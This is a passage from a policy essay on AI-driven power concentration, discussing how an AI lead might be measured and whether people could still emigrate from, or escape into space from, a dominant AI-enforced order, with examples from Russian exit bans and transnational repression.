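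Learning by doing could favour the leaders instead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A company that runs its own model can see its failures and correct them, while the developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what happens on other people's computers. In Sytsma's model, *β* represents this effect, but nobody has yet published a good estimate of its size.

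### What to measure

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) asks whether AI could separate countries as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did, and proposes tracking each country's investment, performance and adoption. These figures would provide much of the data Sytsma's model requires. Economists could estimate *ρ* by measuring how much more widely people use an AI model when it improves, and *β* by checking whether companies with more users make faster progress with the same computing power.

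Investment figures would help estimate *μ*. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of world output. That is close to the bottom of Sytsma's range, which extends to 10 per cent of a bloc's output, a level he compares to wartime mobilisation. If spending rose rapidly towards that level in one bloc but not elsewhere, it would suggest that the bloc was turning income into a lasting hardware advantage.

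Restrictions on access would be a useful test of diffusion. If American companies stopped distillation and Chinese models then went from three months behind to nine, much of the earlier catching up must have depended on access. If the lag stayed at three months, Chinese developers could evidently keep pace by themselves. To test Davidson's argument, governments should also watch where companies build advanced robots and whether any trading bloc's share of world output is rising clearly above half.

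The most important quantity, *λx*, is also the hardest for outsiders to observe. To know whether it has become positive, they would have to find out whether the laboratory with the best AI was pulling ahead because that AI was doing its research. Public tests would show this only after a delay, since a laboratory might use its best models internally for months before releasing them, and figures for national output would show it later still. When an intelligence explosion was under way in Sytsma's simulations, a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer had usually waited too long.

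## Could people still leave under a dominant AI-enforced order?

Even if a leader in AI pulled so far ahead that no rival could challenge it, people who disliked its rules might still be able to move away. They would need permission to leave or a way past the border, and somewhere to live that the leader did not control. Their departure might not put any pressure on the leader, though. East Germany's rulers built a wall to stop losing workers they needed, but a ruler whose machines did most of the work might let everyone go and keep its laws as they were.

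### How software could close a border

Keeping a population in used to take fences and thousands of guards, but Russia now does part of the job with a database of draft notices, which became fully operational in May 2025. Meduza's *St. Petersburg man barred from leaving Russia after receiving draft notice* (2026) reports that a man may not leave the country as soon as officials enter a notice in his name. After 20 days he may not drive, sell property or take out a loan either. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) reports that the database also holds his address, employer, tax filings, pension records, medical data and court history.

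The man in Meduza's story received his notice in April 2026 and tried to leave through Belarus, traditionally a safe way out. Border guards stopped him on the road. He then reached Minsk by train without being checked, but airport officials turned him away from flights to Tbilisi and Yerevan. The Kyiv Post reports that Belarusian officials have since confirmed to the press that they enforce the exit bans in Russia's database.

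This system needs only linked records, not advanced AI, though AI could help officials pick out travellers before they reach a checkpoint. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records. It would warn of journeys by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China. The proposal concerned arrivals, but the same comparison could flag somebody heading for a border. OpenAI banned the user and could not confirm whether anyone had used such a tool.

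A government that controls payments and documents can still act against people who have already left. In the summer of 2026 Vladimir Putin signed a law against Russians abroad who have been convicted in their absence. It freezes their Russian bank accounts, stops them selling property and denies them new passports, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law restricting the rights of Kremlin critics living abroad* (2026). Domańska (2026), in *Russia*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, adds that they lose the right to inherit and that nobody in Russia can act for them under a power of attorney. She thinks the government also wants to discourage other people from emigrating. Aleksandrova (2026) reports in *Russia strips rights of citizens abroad in sweeping new 'traitor' law* that lawyers called the result a "de facto loss of citizenship".

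Russia cannot, however, freeze a salary in a German bank. Domańska expects that several thousand people may need identity papers within a few years, and European governments could issue their own, as host countries did with Nansen passports for refugees between the world wars. But both protections depend on banks and governments that Moscow does not control. If a single AI-run system handled payments and identity for most of the world, whoever controlled it could cut off an emigrant almost anywhere.

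### Pursuit across borders

Governments also target emigrants physically. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), the latest count by the advocacy organisation Freedom House, recorded 126 such incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have tried to silence critics abroad. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* reports that 30 did so that year, and that China, Vietnam and Russia were the most active.

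Most of these incidents, 97 of the 126, were detentions or unlawful deportations, which required help from the country where the emigrant was staying. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China, although other countries had offered to take them. Its deputy foreign minister said sending them helped Thailand avoid retaliation from China. Kenya admitted that its police had helped Ugandan agents seize the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, and officials defended the operation partly by citing trade with Uganda.

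Host governments sometimes help by mistake. Eleven of the incidents involved Interpol, through which national police forces share information about wanted people. Red Notices are requests for police to find and detain someone, and Interpol has 45 staff to review more than 10,000 of them a year. Even after introducing extra checks on Russia, Interpol approved 90 per cent of Russian requests, according to leaked documents that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite. AI might help reviewers catch politically motivated requests, but it might also help governments write more convincing ones.

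The count leaves out online threats and measures like Russia's new law. Still, physical pursuit reaches very few of the roughly 300 million people who live outside the country of their birth, partly because it takes staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against critics at home and abroad that appeared to involve at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, as well as AI models. Its tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials. If AI did nearly all of this work, a government could harass ordinary emigrants as well as prominent ones, but it would still need foreign police to send most of them home.

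### Why a secure ruler might let people go

A ruler who could easily close the border might see no reason to. Governments stop people from leaving because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or because they fear what exiles might organise abroad. A ruler with enough loyal AI systems would not need these people and would have little to fear from them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that such a ruler would probably not have to restrict the spread of ideas. The same reasoning applies to most emigration.

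They also point out that people with very different aims might want a lasting order. A libertarian group, for example, might try to stop anyone from ever interfering with individual freedom. AI systems that enforced its constitution could protect the right to leave more reliably than today's courts do.

Autocracies already let many people leave. *No Way In or Out* (Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia, 2024) reports that blanket bans on leaving, like North Korea's, are now rare. But at least 55 governments restrict movement to punish or control people they see as opponents, 38 of them by refusing, seizing or cancelling documents. Some governments expel their opponents. In February 2023, Nicaragua flew 222 political prisoners to the United States and then took away their citizenship.

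But even a secure ruler would have reason to stop certain people from leaving. An engineer who knew of a flaw in its AI systems could take that knowledge to a rival. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a dominant institution might choose a less effective kind of AI for its more stable goals, and would then have to stop anyone from developing a more effective kind. It could not easily let specialists leave to develop one abroad. Rulers may also have reasons unrelated to security, such as pride or a belief that leaving is treason. Automation would weaken the usual motives for holding people, but it would also make holding them cheaper. If the cost fell close to zero, a ruler might keep the border shut for a trivial reason.

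### Whether any destination would be independent

Being allowed to leave helps little if every destination has the same ruler. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that a world government would end what he calls voting with one's feet, so nobody could escape by moving if that government became corrupt or oppressive. He also thinks people choose more carefully when they move than when they vote. They have more reason to study the alternatives before moving because they will get the government they choose, whereas one ballot almost never decides an election.

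Somin favours open borders, and he concedes that a world government might remove barriers between the countries it absorbed. This would be a large gain for many people, because rich countries now refuse entry to most of those who want to come. But moving to another region would help only with matters that regions still controlled. People who moved would still be subject to the central government's police and AI systems. Somin adds that a world government might restrict internal migration, as many national governments do.

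People with no exit might still be able to vote out a bad world government, but only while it stayed democratic. Somin supposes that such a government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The risk over a century is then 63 per cent, by the same calculation used earlier for a constant yearly risk of overthrow. Somin puts it at 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that democracy survives. The correct figure makes his argument stronger.

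A dominant power could deprive emigrants of refuge without governing the whole world. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in June 2026 that most countries without their own frontier models (the most capable AI systems) face a bleak future. He doubts that they would still be sovereign in a relevant sense. Europeans might be richer than today but unable to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases. If he is right, they could hardly refuse the much smaller request to hand over an emigrant.

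Thailand handed the Uyghurs over to China although China had no monopoly on anything as important as AI might become. A country that ran its hospitals and factories on a foreign model would be more exposed to pressure, because the supplier could withdraw the model overnight. Foreigners experienced a mild version of this in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

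Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months they wait. They could afford it, but they would need about 3 million advanced American chips, and probably American AI coding tools to begin with, so the United States could obstruct the project. He thinks the project probably won't happen. He would prefer that these countries hold on to things the leader needs, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and modern factories.

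His argument is more convincing about bargaining power than about refuge. A leader that did not mind people leaving would have no reason to demand their return. Emigrants would have somewhere to go as long as two hostile powers both had frontier AI, since each might welcome the other's dissidents, as the West welcomed dissidents from the Soviet bloc. Smaller countries could threaten to change suppliers, or run downloadable models if a supplier cut them off, although Leicht expects these models to fall further behind. Refuge would become very scarce only if a single supplier was left and it wanted people back.

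### What departures would cost the ruler

Suppose that taxes on workers supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue and that a tenth of its workers emigrate. If they earned average wages, revenue falls by 8 per cent, and the government has a strong reason to win them back. Now suppose that automated production supplies 95 per cent of revenue and taxes on workers only 5 per cent. If a tenth of the workers leave, revenue falls by 0.5 per cent. Even if they all left, it would fall by only 5 per cent, less than the 8 per cent lost in the first case.

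Departures also save governments money. If each government collects 100 in revenue and spends 20 on services for its people, losing a tenth of those people saves 2. After that saving, the state that taxes workers is still 6 worse off, but the automated state is 1.5 better off and might even pay people to leave.

Automation could also weaken protest. In the first example from Gehlbach's model, citizens found it worth giving up 0.25 to organise when an exodus would have left the ruler with only 0.2. If machines raised what the ruler would have left to 0.7, organising would win the citizens a policy worth only 0.25, no more than they gave up to organise. They would therefore keep quiet and accept the 0.2 they could get by leaving.

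*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, both compare such governments with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or another resource. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government with enough revenue from AI would depend less on its citizens' skills, and that this might remove one of the main drivers of democracy. Venezuela, an oil exporter, is a suggestive example. Nearly 8 million people, roughly a quarter of its population, left after 2014, and Maduro stayed in power until American soldiers seized him. But Venezuela's oil revenue also collapsed in those years, so repression did much to keep him in power. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found oil.

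Emigrants might gain leverage for a while before they lose it, because most governments still depend heavily on taxing workers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12 per cent when public services expand with demand, but the deficit grows because income shifts towards lightly taxed capital. If foreign investors own all the new capital, even more of the income escapes tax. Such a government would badly need its remaining taxpayers, at least until it found a way to tax automation.

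A few people would matter much more than the average. Engineers who maintained the AI systems could do serious damage by leaving, especially if they took a model's weights with them. Their leverage would last until AI could do the maintenance.

Exit can protect the people who leave even if it puts no pressure on the ruler. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recount that El Salvador pursued two lawyers, Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, through Interpol, and that they faced extradition proceedings in Spain before Spain granted them asylum in 2026. Their escape has had no obvious effect on El Salvador's government, but it kept them out of its prisons. People too ill, too poor or too attached to their families to move would gain nothing from such an exit, and they would lose some of the neighbours most willing to speak up for them.

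### Leaving for space

If nobody on Earth could offer refuge, people might try to leave for space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a dominant institution to forbid unauthorised space travel, because settlers beyond its control could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. The institution could be less strict once its own expeditions had taken every resource within reach. But they note that if many independent groups sent out waves of settlers in different directions, central control might become permanently impossible, which would also be a form of lock-in.

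To keep control, the institution would have to become dominant before anyone else could leave, and then watch every launch site or settle space first. Its distant outposts would also have to stay loyal even when messages between them took years or longer. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is possible if each expedition carries AI systems with the same stable goals and a predetermined procedure for settling differences.

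To escape control, several groups would need spacecraft before any single power could stop them, and their settlements would have to survive without supplies from home. They would also have to avoid being overtaken. Suppose settlers travel at speed *v* to a star *d* light-years away, and a faster ship follows at speed *u*, with both speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. The settlers arrive first only if their head start in years is greater than

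*d* / *v* − *d* / *u*.

The nearest star beyond the sun is about 4.2 light-years away. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, settlers would take 420 years to get there. Pursuers travelling twice as fast would take 210, so the settlers would need a head start of more than 210 years to arrive first. If the settlers travelled at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the pursuers at 95 per cent, a head start of about three months would be enough. Early settlers in slow ships would therefore be easy to overtake, and a lasting escape probably requires ships close to the fastest that anyone will ever build. Even then, arriving first would help only if defending a star system were easier than conquering it.

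Few ordinary people could leave in this way. The first interstellar travellers might well be AI systems, or groups rich enough to build a ship. Independence would not guarantee freedom for the people on board. A new settlement could become a tyranny whose subjects had no spacecraft, and no outside power could reach it in time to help them.

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill favors delaying large-scale space settlement so that nobody takes most of space before the world has decided how to share it. He suggests that new laws or treaties could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. While other states were still strong enough to enforce it, this rule could stop the leading power from claiming other star systems. But if one power came to control the agreement, it could use the same rule to stop everyone else from leaving.
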